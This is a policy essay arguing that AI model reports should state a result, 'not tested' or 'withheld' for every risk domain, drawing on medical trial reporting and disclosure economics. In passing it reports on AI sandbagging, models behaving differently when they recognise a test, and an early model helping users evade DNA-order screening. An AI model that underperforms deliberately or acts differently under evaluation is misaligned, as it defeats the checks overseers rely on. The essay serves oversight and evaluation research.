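# Reporting templates that require a statement on every risk domain in AI evaluations

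## What is a silent omission, and what would a required statement put in its place?

AI developers usually publish a model report, often called a system card or model card, with each new model. It describes what the model can do, what risks it might carry and how they tested it. Much of the report deals with risk domains, which are classes of harm that testing can address, such as biological weapons, cyberattack or loss of control over the model. Developers mostly choose which tests to write up, and *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) describes the result as an inconsistent set of evaluations with gaps that are very hard to define. One proposed remedy is a compulsory form with a fixed list of risk domains. Whoever issues the report must write something about each domain, even if it is only that nobody ran a test.

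An invented case shows the problem. A developer releases a model with a forty-page model report. Fifteen pages cover biology, where the model gave untrained volunteers no more help than a search engine did. Another ten cover cyberattack, where it solved 3 of 40 hacking tasks. Both are good results, in the sense that the model looks safe. Manipulation, which here means changing what people believe or do by deceiving them or playing on their weaknesses, does not come up at all. A reader who notices the gap can think of several explanations:

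- Nobody tested for it, perhaps because the team had no test it trusted or ran out of time before the release.
- Somebody tested for it and found nothing worrying, and the authors left the result out because it was dull.
- Somebody tested for it and found the model alarmingly good at it, and the developer kept the result back.
- The authors thought about manipulation and judged it irrelevant, say because they built the model to write code.
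- A draft had a section on manipulation, which fell out in editing.

All five histories produce the same forty-page report, so even a careful reader can't tell them apart. This is a silent omission, which means that a domain, test or result is missing from a report and nothing in the report shows that it is missing. A reader who has never thought of manipulation as a risk will not notice the gap.

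Manipulation is a realistic choice for the missing domain because an informed reader would have some reason to look for it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from a conference in Singapore, lists psychological manipulation among the capabilities that testers need to assess, alongside cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear ones. Google DeepMind has also added manipulation to its safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

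Here is the same invented report with the form in front of it:

| Risk domain | Entry |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Result: volunteers with the model did no better than volunteers with a search engine |
| Cyberattack | Result: the model solved 3 of 40 tasks |
| Manipulation | The developer must enter a result, or "not tested" with the reason, or "withheld" with the reason and who required it |

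The five histories now look different in the report. If nobody ran a test, the developer writes "not tested" and says why. A developer that thought manipulation irrelevant to a coding model also writes "not tested", but has to state that judgement, so other people can disagree with it. A developer with a clean result reports it, even if it is dull. One with a bad result can no longer just leave it out. It must publish the result, write "withheld", or write something false. If a section is lost in editing, its row is empty, and anyone checking the form before publication should notice.

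### Who tests the models, and why they might keep quiet

The biology and cyberattack results in the example come from dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help bring about serious harm if it, or the person using it, tried. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes one such evaluation, of a code-writing model from Meta. Its chemical and biological part covers what the model knows and how well it can design and troubleshoot laboratory protocols. Meta considered two scenarios. In one, people of low or moderate skill get help towards a chemical or biological weapon of medium impact. In the other, highly skilled people get help towards a biological weapon of high impact. Meta concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe in either scenario, but noted that its tests did not cover every capability that could matter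 in real use. The whole field shares this limitation, since current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

Meta was reporting on its own model, but outside organisations and some governments also test models and publish what they find. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that the specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the most advanced models. The UK's AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff, was one of the largest. The non-profits tend to specialise, with Apollo Research working mainly on deception and SecureBio on biological risk. When developers give outsiders non-public information, the testing concentrates on biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear and deception-related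 risks. It is quite possible, then, that no outsider examined manipulation in the invented case, and that nobody meant the omission to signal anything.

A gap can also result from an evaluator's dependence on the developer. Outside evaluators normally have access to a model before release because the developer grants it. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), these engagements typically happen when companies opt in to them, or commission and pay for them. Developers decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats, according to a review of earlier work in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator that wants to test the next model has to stay on good terms with the developer, and so may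 feel pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that would jeopardize the relationship.

Suppose such an evaluator finds something bad about manipulation. Publishing it could lose them the next contract, and publishing a falsely reassuring result could ruin their reputation if the truth came out. Leaving manipulation out carries almost no risk, since no reader was promised a section on it. A required statement would change those incentives, and if the developer objected, the evaluator could point out that every evaluator has to fill in that row. This argument rests more on incentives than on documented cases, and some evaluators surely resist the pressure, but the terms on which they work do allow them to leave findings out.

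METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, has been unusually open about those terms. In the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies had no right to approve the final publication. METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. But a company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise such information, and METR did not flag every instance. Readers therefore could not be sure that the report showed every place where something had been left out.

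Closer access does not rule out silent omissions either. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting "embedded" evaluators, outsiders with access to internal systems much like an employee's. Tensions over publishing their findings already threaten the independence of these evaluations, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) set out options for what the public might learn from such an assessment, ranging from a detailed report to nothing, not even that it took place. They recommend the detailed report, with a narrow right for the developer to redact sensitive material and a note from the evaluator on whether the redactions matter to the conclusions. They also warn that developers may be more willing to commission a one-off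 assessment when they expect it to go well. A domain can therefore be left out before any testing begins. Experts have reached little consensus on how to disclose the results of external evaluations, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

### The model from medicine

The idea of making authors account for what is missing comes from medical research. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get a treatment and which get the alternative. For decades, many published trials left out things a doctor would need to know, such as how many patients had dropped out and why. Two groups drew up proposals for better reporting in 1994, and these led to CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, in 1996. Its developers revised it in 2001 and 2010. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, a checklist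 of 30 items plus a diagram. More than 300 people took part in the survey that shaped it, including statisticians, clinicians, journal editors and a few patient representatives.

Both the statement and its companion guide open with a line from the medical statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". In the same spirit, Hopewell and colleagues encourage authors to acknowledge when they did not do something. CONSORT has no legal force of its own. Journals endorse it, and its developers want authors to submit a completed checklist with their manuscript. (Journals that endorse it do publish more complete reports, though nobody has proved that the endorsement is the cause.)

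Two parts of CONSORT matter most here, and the clearer one is the participant flow diagram. *CONSORT 2025 Flow Diagram* (2025) is a blank template with boxes running from enrolment to analysis. Nearly every line ends in a space for a number, and most of the boxes for people who dropped out also carry the instruction "give reasons". In an invented trial, researchers assess 520 people and exclude 120: 80 did not meet the criteria, 30 declined and 10 were excluded for other reasons. They randomly assign the remaining 400 to two groups of 200. In the treatment group, they lose touch with 9 people, exclude 3 from the analysis and analyse the other 188. The numbers have to add up, so if the report showed 188 people analysed and accounted for only 5 others, any reader could subtract and ask what happened to the remaining seven.

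The missing patients matter because they are seldom a random sample. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who miss their follow-up because their illness flared up or the treatment harmed them. Leaving these people out without saying so makes the treatment look better than it is. Authors sometimes justify an exclusion with the phrase "protocol deviation", but under the guide this is not enough, and they should give the exact reason. An AI developer who writes "not tested" would likewise have to explain exactly why.

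The subtraction works because readers know the starting total. If 400 people entered the trial, the report has to account for all 400. Most model reports give no such total, so a reader who sees results for two risk domains cannot tell whether that is two out of two or two out of twelve. A list of domains, fixed before anyone knows the results, would supply the total. Domains are harder to count than patients, though, because somebody has to decide where one domain ends and the next begins, and a badly drawn list would leave gaps of its own.

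The other part is item 27 of the checklist, "All harms or unintended events in each group". Authors should give, for each group, the number of people at risk, the deaths, the withdrawals because of harm and the number of people with at least one harmful event. If the researchers looked for a harm systematically, they should report it even when they found no cases. One example in the guide, from a trial of malaria drugs in pregnancy, is a table with a row for rash that shows two cases under one of the three treatments and zero under each of the other two. Without the zeros, a doctor could not tell whether no woman on those two treatments had a rash or nobody had checked. Hopewell and colleagues also strongly discourage authors from setting a threshold and reporting only the harms that pass it. When other researchers reanalysed patient data from six trials of the drug gabapentin, they found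 evidence of important harms that the published reports had not disclosed.

Item 27 requires less than the proposed AI form would. The people running a trial still choose which harms to look for systematically, and CONSORT has no list of harms that every trial must mention. If nobody asked the patients about rashes, the report doesn't need a row for them. The AI form would have the same rows for every developer, so a developer who never looked for manipulation would have to say so.

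### Complete descriptions and complete coverage

"Complete" can mean two things here. A description of a test is complete when a reader can see which version of the model the testers used, what tasks they set, how they scored the answers, and whom they compared the model with. Coverage is complete when the report accounts for every domain on the list, whether or not anyone tested it. CONSORT deals with both. Many of its items concern how the researchers ran the trial, and its flow diagram is meant to account for every participant.

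A report can do well on description and badly on coverage, or the reverse. The invented developer might describe its biology test in enough detail for a rival to repeat it, and still leave out manipulation. Another developer might write "low risk" beside every domain without giving any basis for the rating. Existing proposals for AI lean towards description. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), for instance, is a standard for how fully a model report describes its dangerous capability evaluations. Reuel and colleagues built a tool that, among other things, checks how many of the expected details accompany a published result, which it can do only if a result already exists.

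They also chose not to make any field compulsory. They argue that forms evaluators must fill in by hand duplicate work already done for model reports, and that this kind of documentation has historically not been widely adopted. For descriptions of tests, that seems sensible, because a half-filled record is still more useful than none. The same reasoning does not apply to coverage, because if a developer skips the manipulation row, readers still have to guess among the same five explanations. Stating coverage is also much less work, at least for untested domains, where an honest entry takes a sentence or two.

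A form can have every row filled and still mislead readers. Suppose the invented developer did test for manipulation and found that the model changed volunteers' minds on a political question twice as often as a trained human persuader. In the form it writes, "Result: some persuasive ability, in line with expectations." That entry fills the row but understates the result. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information rarely shows whether negative findings "were softened or withheld", and a required statement addresses only the withholding. It could conceivably make the softening worse, because evaluators who can no longer skip an awkward domain may describe it mildly instead. Charnock and colleagues see a risk of softening when evaluators depend on a developer for future work or grow close to its staff. They propose rotating evaluators, cooling-off periods before evaluators take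 a job with the developer, and disclosure of conflicts of interest. A complete description of the test would also help, because readers could see the "twice as often" finding and judge it for themselves.

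## What do AI safety reports leave out now?

Current model reports are much longer than the invented one and cover more domains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, is about 210 pages long. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). SecureBio, an outside evaluator, reports its findings on Astra in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

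The table compares these three reports across six domains. Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities by thresholds, and "Critical" is a higher threshold than "High". "No section" means the contents list has no heading for the domain. "Not tracked" means the domain is outside the three categories of dangerous capability OpenAI tracks.

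| Risk domain | Anthropic, 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, 17 November 2026 | SecureBio, 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Result: could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace rare experts | Result: both models meet the High threshold | Result, for biology only: far above the median human expert on knowledge tests |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No section | Not tracked | Outside its stated scope |
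| Cyberattack | Result: the strongest cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic had released | Result: both models meet the Critical threshold | Outside its stated scope |
| Automated AI research | Result: risk still low | Result: Astra meets the High threshold, Sol does not | Outside its stated scope |
| Misalignment | Result: risk of catastrophic harm low, previously "very low" | Result: similar to the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests | Outside its stated scope |
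| Manipulation | Result: "inconclusive" | Not tracked | Outside its stated scope |

None of the cells reads "not tested" or "withheld". The missing heading for nuclear weapons doesn't prove that nobody tested for that risk, since a developer can include a few questions about nuclear material in a general set of harmful requests. SecureBio's gaps are easier to interpret because it describes its purpose as assessing biological misuse and the safeguards against it. Readers wouldn't expect it to include a cyber result, but they still have to look elsewhere to find out whether anyone has one.

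In its summary, Anthropic explicitly reports some things it looked for and did not find. Its monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging", which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Anthropic also reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) in Fable 5.1. Like the zeros in the malaria trial's table of rashes, these statements are useful because they show that somebody checked. None of them is about a domain that Anthropic left untested.

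Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The layout of the new card seems to have changed little. The section-by-section review in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists biology, cyber and influence campaigns under the same section numbers as in September.

### Where the list of domains comes from

Developers mostly take their headings from their own safety frameworks, which list the dangers they commit to monitoring. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and its assessment of dangerous capabilities has a part for each. Anthropic has a threshold for harmful manipulation, and its card has a section on influence campaigns. A reader comparing the two companies on manipulation therefore finds a result for Anthropic but no tracked category for OpenAI. A December 2025 study of twelve developers' frameworks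 found that nine of them monitored between two and four domains, and that most did not explain the choice. Readers therefore often can't learn from the framework why a report leaves out a domain.

Google DeepMind would need two columns in the table because it splits its reporting between two kinds of document. Its frontier safety page directs readers to separate safety reports for full evaluation results and to model cards for a summary. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) is one such summary. The older Gemini 3 Pro has a separate safety report, in which Google DeepMind describes how it identified the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios where the model could help an attacker do severe harm. It drew on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement, and it calls the resulting harm estimates highly uncertain. That report at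 least mentions nuclear weapons, but a reader who opened only a model card could think Google had skipped a domain that it covers in the safety report.

A broad heading can also hide a gap. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) tabulates what seven developers had evaluated by July 2025 and puts biology and chemistry in one row. For Claude Opus 4 it lists ten evaluations, none with chemistry in its name. They include a trial of whether the model helped people acquire a bioweapon, two sets of virology tasks and a test of evading the checks on DNA orders. In Anthropic's September 2026 card, the heading for evaluations run by people covers chemistry and biology, but the heading for automated evaluations mentions only biology. The first row of the table above records a result for "chemical and biological weapons", but most of the evidence behind it may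 well be biological.

The same 2025 table has an entry of "None" for DeepSeek's R1 model. The Future of Life Institute could see this gap because it had chosen the table's rows in advance and looked for information to put in each. An outsider can do little more than identify the gap, since only DeepSeek could say whether it had run tests without publishing the results.

### Gaps inside a domain that has a result

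A report can give pages of results on a domain and still leave out the one readers most need. On manipulation, Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and its targets were simulated people. Both reasons sound fair, and stating them is much better than dropping the section, but they leave open whether the model is dangerously good at manipulation. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 ranked that model slightly below Mythos 5.1 on the company's influence test. Because the Mythos 5.1 result was inconclusive, the ranking does not settle much about how dangerous Opus 5.5 is.

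Biology has a different gap. Mowshowitz objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what result would cross its higher biological threshold. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had people use the model on demanding scientific tasks, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). No report from these exercises scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that these results fall short of the threshold, but readers can't tell whether an estimate of 30 days, for example, would have changed Anthropic's conclusion.

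In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) argues that Anthropic's misalignment results for Mythos 5.2 include little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour, including whether it made the model behave better or worse. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would look safer than it is. In Anthropic's automated audit, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

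A form with one row per domain would not catch any of these gaps, since Anthropic could truthfully enter a result in every row.

Developers also choose which version of a model to report on. SecureBio had access to Astra from 26 October and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. In one test, SecureBio asked the model for help getting past the checks that companies making DNA to order use to catch dangerous sequences. An early version of Astra, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models in the same condition had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters. The versions with the public product's full safeguards had refused every request throughout.

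SecureBio published both figures on 2 December, about two weeks after the model's release. A developer writing only about the finished product could truthfully have entered "100% refused". *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns about a similar practice, in which developers report results only for models with safeguards on. This makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if somebody bypassed the safeguards.

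Sometimes a developer fills a gap after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and the change log for 9 September lists additions to the alignment section. OpenAI clarified which tests it had built after training the model and expanded on the limits of the work, including that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The change log is good practice because it shows readers what OpenAI added.

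### What STREAM grades

Missing details of this kind are what *STREAM (ChemBio)* is for. Researchers from several organisations, including METR and SecureBio, published the standard in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, on chemical and biological risks. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

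| Group | Number of criteria | One thing a grader looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which results would show that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions in the test |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version of the model |
| Model performance | 3 | How uncertain the scores are, and how many times the testers ran the test |
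| Baseline performance | 5 | How well people did, if the testers compared the model with people |
| Results interpretation | 5 | How long staff had to interpret the results before release |

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example through careful prompting. The criterion in the table's first row covers exactly what Mowshowitz found missing from the Mythos 5.2 biology results. A strict grader would leave those results out, though, because they come from people working with the model and not from a benchmark.

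A grader gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. No ordinary test is graded on all 28, because some criteria are alternatives. Three apply only if people mark the answers, three only if another model does, three only if the testers compared the model with humans, and two only if they did not. The other 17 apply to every test. A multiple-choice test with an answer key is therefore graded on 20 criteria if it includes a human comparison and 19 if it doesn't. If either people or a model marks the answers, the totals rise to 23 and 22.

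The STREAM team graded three model reports from spring 2025, and none did well. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 on any test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23. All three reports failed the same seven criteria. These counts are generous because they include partly met criteria, and 11 criteria met only in part would earn just 5.5 points out of 20. The developers have since replaced all these models and changed their reports considerably, so the scores don't apply to the reports of late 2026.

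*STREAM (ChemBio)* also gives examples of missing details that make results hard to interpret. OpenAI changed the multiple-choice questions in a published benchmark on laboratory protocols to open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. That was probably an improvement, but a reader who does not know exactly what changed cannot compare the new score with the old ones. Another common problem is a claim that a model scored "above human average" with no clear account of who the humans were, which matters because beating first-year students is a very different result from beating working virologists.

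For silent omissions, however, STREAM has a serious blind spot, because it grades description and not coverage. A domain with no test in it has nothing to grade, so it loses no points. The same goes for a missing test within biology. Suppose a developer ran two biology tests, and its account of one meets 18 of 20 criteria and its account of the other only 6. It would look better if it deleted the second account. (I know of no sign that anyone has done this.)

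This is partly a matter of scope. STREAM states that it is a standard for the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests or of the conclusions drawn from them. It also says that extending the standard to other domains, such as cybersecurity, should be fairly straightforward. An extension would help developers describe their cyber tests, but it would still need a separate rule requiring developers with no cyber test to say so.

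STREAM contains a small version of such a rule. Testers who made no comparison with humans should explain why one would not have been suitable or feasible, and offer some other point of comparison. That is close to "not tested, with the reason", applied to one detail of one test. STREAM also lets a developer keep dangerous details out of the public report if a third party vouches for them. It does not apply either idea to whole risk domains.

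### Two wider counts

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose, comes closer to a fixed template. It starts from a list of indicators, and a company that discloses nothing on one of them loses the point. The average score was 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Some companies may have become more secretive, but the indicators and the set of companies also changed between the two editions, so a company could have disclosed exactly as much in both years and scored lower in the second. The index also covers much besides safety testing, so readers cannot tell from a low score which risk domains a company left out.

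Reuel and colleagues published the largest count of missing details in June 2026. They audited about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, to see what information came with each. Many of these benchmarks test things like mathematics or coding rather than dangerous capabilities, so the audit shows how the field reports tests in general.

The reporting was poor by almost every measure. The team first checked whether reports included the basic fields a reader needs to repeat a test, such as the wording of the prompt and the temperature, a number that controls how random a model's answers are. They counted each combination of model, benchmark and scoring method as one entry, and 96.5% of entries lacked at least one basic field. Where the team could pair a developer's report with an outside party's, the developers had filled in 0.0% of the fields and the outside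 parties 16.6%.

They also measured how well each benchmark's documentation matched their list of what it should contain. The median was 10.7%. The list is long, and nobody had asked the benchmarks' creators to follow it, so I would put less weight on this figure than on the missing settings.

Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. This matters for safety reports because developers do most of their own testing. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the evaluations in its September card in-house. Reuel and colleagues could compare results from different organisations in only a small share of cases, and in 51.9% of those cases the results differed by more than their 5% threshold. Different settings may explain some of the differences, but so many settings are unreported that it is hard to tell.

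All these percentages are shares of published results. If a developer tests a model for manipulation, dislikes the result and never publishes it, the audit's figures are the same as if the test had never happened.

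## What can a reader infer from silence, from "not tested" and from "withheld"?

Readers can sometimes draw conclusions from a missing result. If a developer reports on biology and cyberattack but not on manipulation, a suspicious reader may reason that a good result would have gone into the report. Economists have studied this kind of inference for more than forty years, mostly in markets where sellers know more than buyers. Some models imply that a compulsory template would be pointless, because readers would already treat every gap as bad news. In others, readers often can't do this because they don't know whether a result exists, which the labels "not tested" and "withheld" would tell them.

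### Why silence might count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100 each. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. The seller can't lie about the number but can keep quiet or state only a minimum. If the seller keeps quiet, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with any apples, say three, could have charged more by stating that there were at least three. Buyers likewise take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven apples would have claimed seven. The seller gains nothing by being vague and might as well reveal the true number.

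Smith's Stanford University slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate the same logic with students' grades. The grades are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and each student can show theirs to an employer or say nothing. If only students above 3.8 show their grades, the silent ones average 2.9. A student with 3.5 doesn't want an employer to assume 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 now shows their grade. That lowers the silent students' average to 2.45, which gives everyone above 2.45 a reason to show theirs. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a student with the lowest possible grade has nothing to gain from showing it.

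In Grossman's model, a law requiring particular disclosures adds nothing to a law against lying, because sellers disclose everything anyway. This is a serious argument against mandatory reporting templates. If the model held for AI, developers with clean manipulation results would publish them, readers would assume the worst about those who didn't, and a compulsory row for manipulation would be unnecessary.

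However, the argument depends on strong assumptions. Sellers can't lie, because buyers can check any claim afterwards at no cost, and disclosure is free. Buyers know that the seller has the information, and they follow the chain of reasoning to its end. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. Milgrom acknowledges that the model takes verification to an extreme, since buyers can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of a model report can't check such a statement. The form would replace it with a dozen or so smaller ones, each about a single domain, which an outsider has a better chance of checking.

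Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. This version seems closer to the situation of a busy reader with a 210-page system card. If a summary has room for two domains and the developer picks biology and cyberattack, the reader should assume that the manipulation result was no better than the less favourable of those two. Selective reporting is then normal even when the salesman is honest and the buyer is clever. With fixed rows, the developer would no longer choose which domains to report.

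### When the reader doesn't know whether a result exists

Company managers often keep quiet about things they could reveal without harm, such as their own earnings forecasts. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why. One explanation from this work, which Jung and Kwon (1988) developed further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, is that investors may not know whether a manager has any information. They can't tell whether a silent manager knows nothing or is hiding something bad, so only some of the information comes out.

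Smith's students show how this stops the unravelling. Suppose that 40% of them have not received their grades yet and cannot prove it. They have to stay silent, and on average they are ordinary students with a grade of 3.0. A student with 2.3 can now keep quiet and pass for one of them. A student with 3.5 still does better by speaking. Somewhere between the two is a threshold grade, T, at which a student does equally well either way, and it has to equal the average grade of everyone who is silent:

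T = [pμ + (1 − p)F(T)m(T)] / [p + (1 − p)F(T)]

Here p is the share of students without grades, μ is the average grade of all students, F(T) is the share of graded students below the threshold, and m(T) is the average grade of those students. The numerator adds up the grades of the two silent groups, and the denominator is their combined size. With p at 40%, T is about 2.77, so every student below 2.77 hides successfully. With p at 10%, T falls to about 2.48, and as p approaches zero it falls towards 2.0, which is Grossman's result. People can therefore hide more when it is more plausible that they have nothing to report.

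When an AI developer says nothing about a risk domain, the developer very plausibly didn't test it, because most developers' frameworks cover only a few domains. A developer that stays silent about an alarming manipulation result is therefore hard to distinguish from the many that have no result to report.

Readers would benefit from knowing whether a result exists, even if they never see it. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye later studied a market in which each investor has some chance of finding out whether the firm has received information. As that chance rises, the threshold for disclosure falls and firms withhold less. If developers labeled each unreported risk domain "not tested" or "withheld", every reader would know whether a result exists.

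Without labels, readers sometimes learn only by accident that a result existed. Jung and Kwon describe managers who stay silent until investors hear bad news elsewhere, then release information showing that things are not quite so bad. The late release reveals that they had been withholding information. A developer might do the same if an outside group found its model alarmingly persuasive, responding with a milder result of its own from before the launch. But outside news doesn't always make silence easier to interpret. In *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News*, Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2024) add a news source that may be real or fake, and find that no fixed disclosure rule can then be an equilibrium.

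### One hundred models

An invented example for the manipulation row has 100 models. Developers test 60 of them for manipulation, using a test that is always right, and leave the other 40 untested. Thirty per cent of each group is dangerous in this domain, so the tested group contains 18 dangerous models and 42 safe ones, and the untested group contains 12 dangerous and 28 safe.

Without a form, developers publish only the 42 clean results. The other 58 reports don't mention manipulation, 40 because the developer never tested for it and 18 because the results were bad. Thirty of those 58 models are dangerous, so a careful reader who finds nothing about manipulation should put the chance of danger at 0.30/0.58, or about 52%. That is higher than the 30% the reader started from, but far short of the certainty that Grossman's buyers would reach.

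The table shows what the labels would mean under four different practices.

| What developers do | Models marked "not tested" | Models marked "withheld" |
|---|---|---|
| Publish clean results and withhold bad ones | 40, of which 12 dangerous (30%) | 18, all dangerous (100%) |
| Withhold the bad results and half the clean ones | 40, of which 12 dangerous (30%) | 39, of which 18 dangerous (46%) |
| Withhold every result, by rule | 40, of which 12 dangerous (30%) | 60, of which 18 dangerous (30%) |
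| Publish clean results and falsely mark bad ones "not tested" | 58, of which 30 dangerous (52%) | None |

In the top row, the labels split the 58 silent reports into 40 where nobody knows the answer and 18 where the developer knows the result is bad. In the bottom row, all 58 reports are grouped together again under a new label, so the form adds no information. If only some developers lied, the form would still help somewhat. For example, if a third of the developers with bad results lied, "not tested" would cover 46 models, of which 18 (about 39%) would be dangerous. The form's usefulness therefore depends on whether anyone would catch the false entries.

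Honest developers who never ran a test gain the most from truthful labels. In Dye's framework, they cannot credibly show that they know nothing, so readers group them with developers who are hiding something. With the form, their figure falls from 52% to 30%.

Readers' suspicion of silence gives developers a reason to test, and truthful labels can remove that reason. If a developer doesn't yet know whether its model is dangerous and cares only about how the model looks, its choice depends on the probability that readers assign to the model being dangerous. Without the form, testing gives the developer a 70% chance of a clean result, which it publishes, lowering that probability to zero. It also has a 30% chance of a bad result, which it withholds, leaving the probability at 52%. The average is about 16%, compared with 52% if it never tests. With truthful labels, the probability for a tested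 model is either zero or 100%, which averages 30%, the same as for an untested model, so the developer no longer gains anything by testing. Real developers have other reasons to test, such as wanting to know the answer, but a form that made "not tested" an easy answer could lead to less testing. Asking for the reason makes that answer harder to give, and a separate duty to test would address the problem more directly.

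The 30% also depends on untested models being no more dangerous than tested ones, which may not hold, because a developer that suspects a bad result may prefer not to test. If 20 of the 40 untested models were dangerous, an honest "not tested" would mean a 50% chance that the model is dangerous. Even at 30%, the label isn't evidence that a model is safe, since it leaves the reader with whatever they already believed about similar models.

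### The trouble with an informative "withheld"

The top row of the table also has a drawback. A developer that writes "withheld" only when the result is bad has in effect published the result. That may be what the public should get for manipulation, but it is harder to accept in biology, where a developer may have withheld the result so that people who want a weapon wouldn't learn which model could help them. An attacker who can read the form could identify the 18 models worth trying.

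To keep "withheld" from signaling danger, developers have to withhold clean results too. If they withhold half of them, the chance that a withheld result is dangerous falls to 46%, still well above the 30% for all results. Only withholding everything, as in the third row, removes the signal completely, but the public then loses the 42 clean results, which were the most useful part of the old arrangement.

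A rule of this kind would have to apply to every developer and be in place before the results came in. If developers could opt out, those with clean results would publish them, as Grossman's seller would, and readers would soon work out what the remaining "withheld" entries meant. The rule therefore has to forbid developers from publishing good results, which they would surely resent. A "withheld" entry protects the result only if it tells readers nothing about it. A compromise such as the second row gives away something about the result and still keeps useful information from readers.

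If disclosure itself harms developers, they have a reason to withhold results that aren't bad, so readers might not have to assume the worst. Smith notes that firms frequently redact parts of the contracts they have to file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Everyone knows that the firm has the information, so Dye's explanation doesn't apply. Smith thinks it is more likely that firms redact because disclosure would hurt them, for example by giving a competitor information it could use. In the grades example, suppose that showing a grade hurt a student as much as losing 0.2 grade points. Everyone below 2.4 would then keep quiet, and their average would be 2.2, above the minimum of 2.0.

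When an evaluation tests for dangerous capabilities, bad results are riskier to publish than good ones. A biology test that the model failed contains little that an attacker could use, while one that it passed may include a working protocol. A developer that withholds results only for security reasons will therefore withhold mostly those that show a dangerous capability. Readers would be right to treat "withheld for security" as evidence of such a capability, even when the reason is sincere.

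### Neither confirm nor deny

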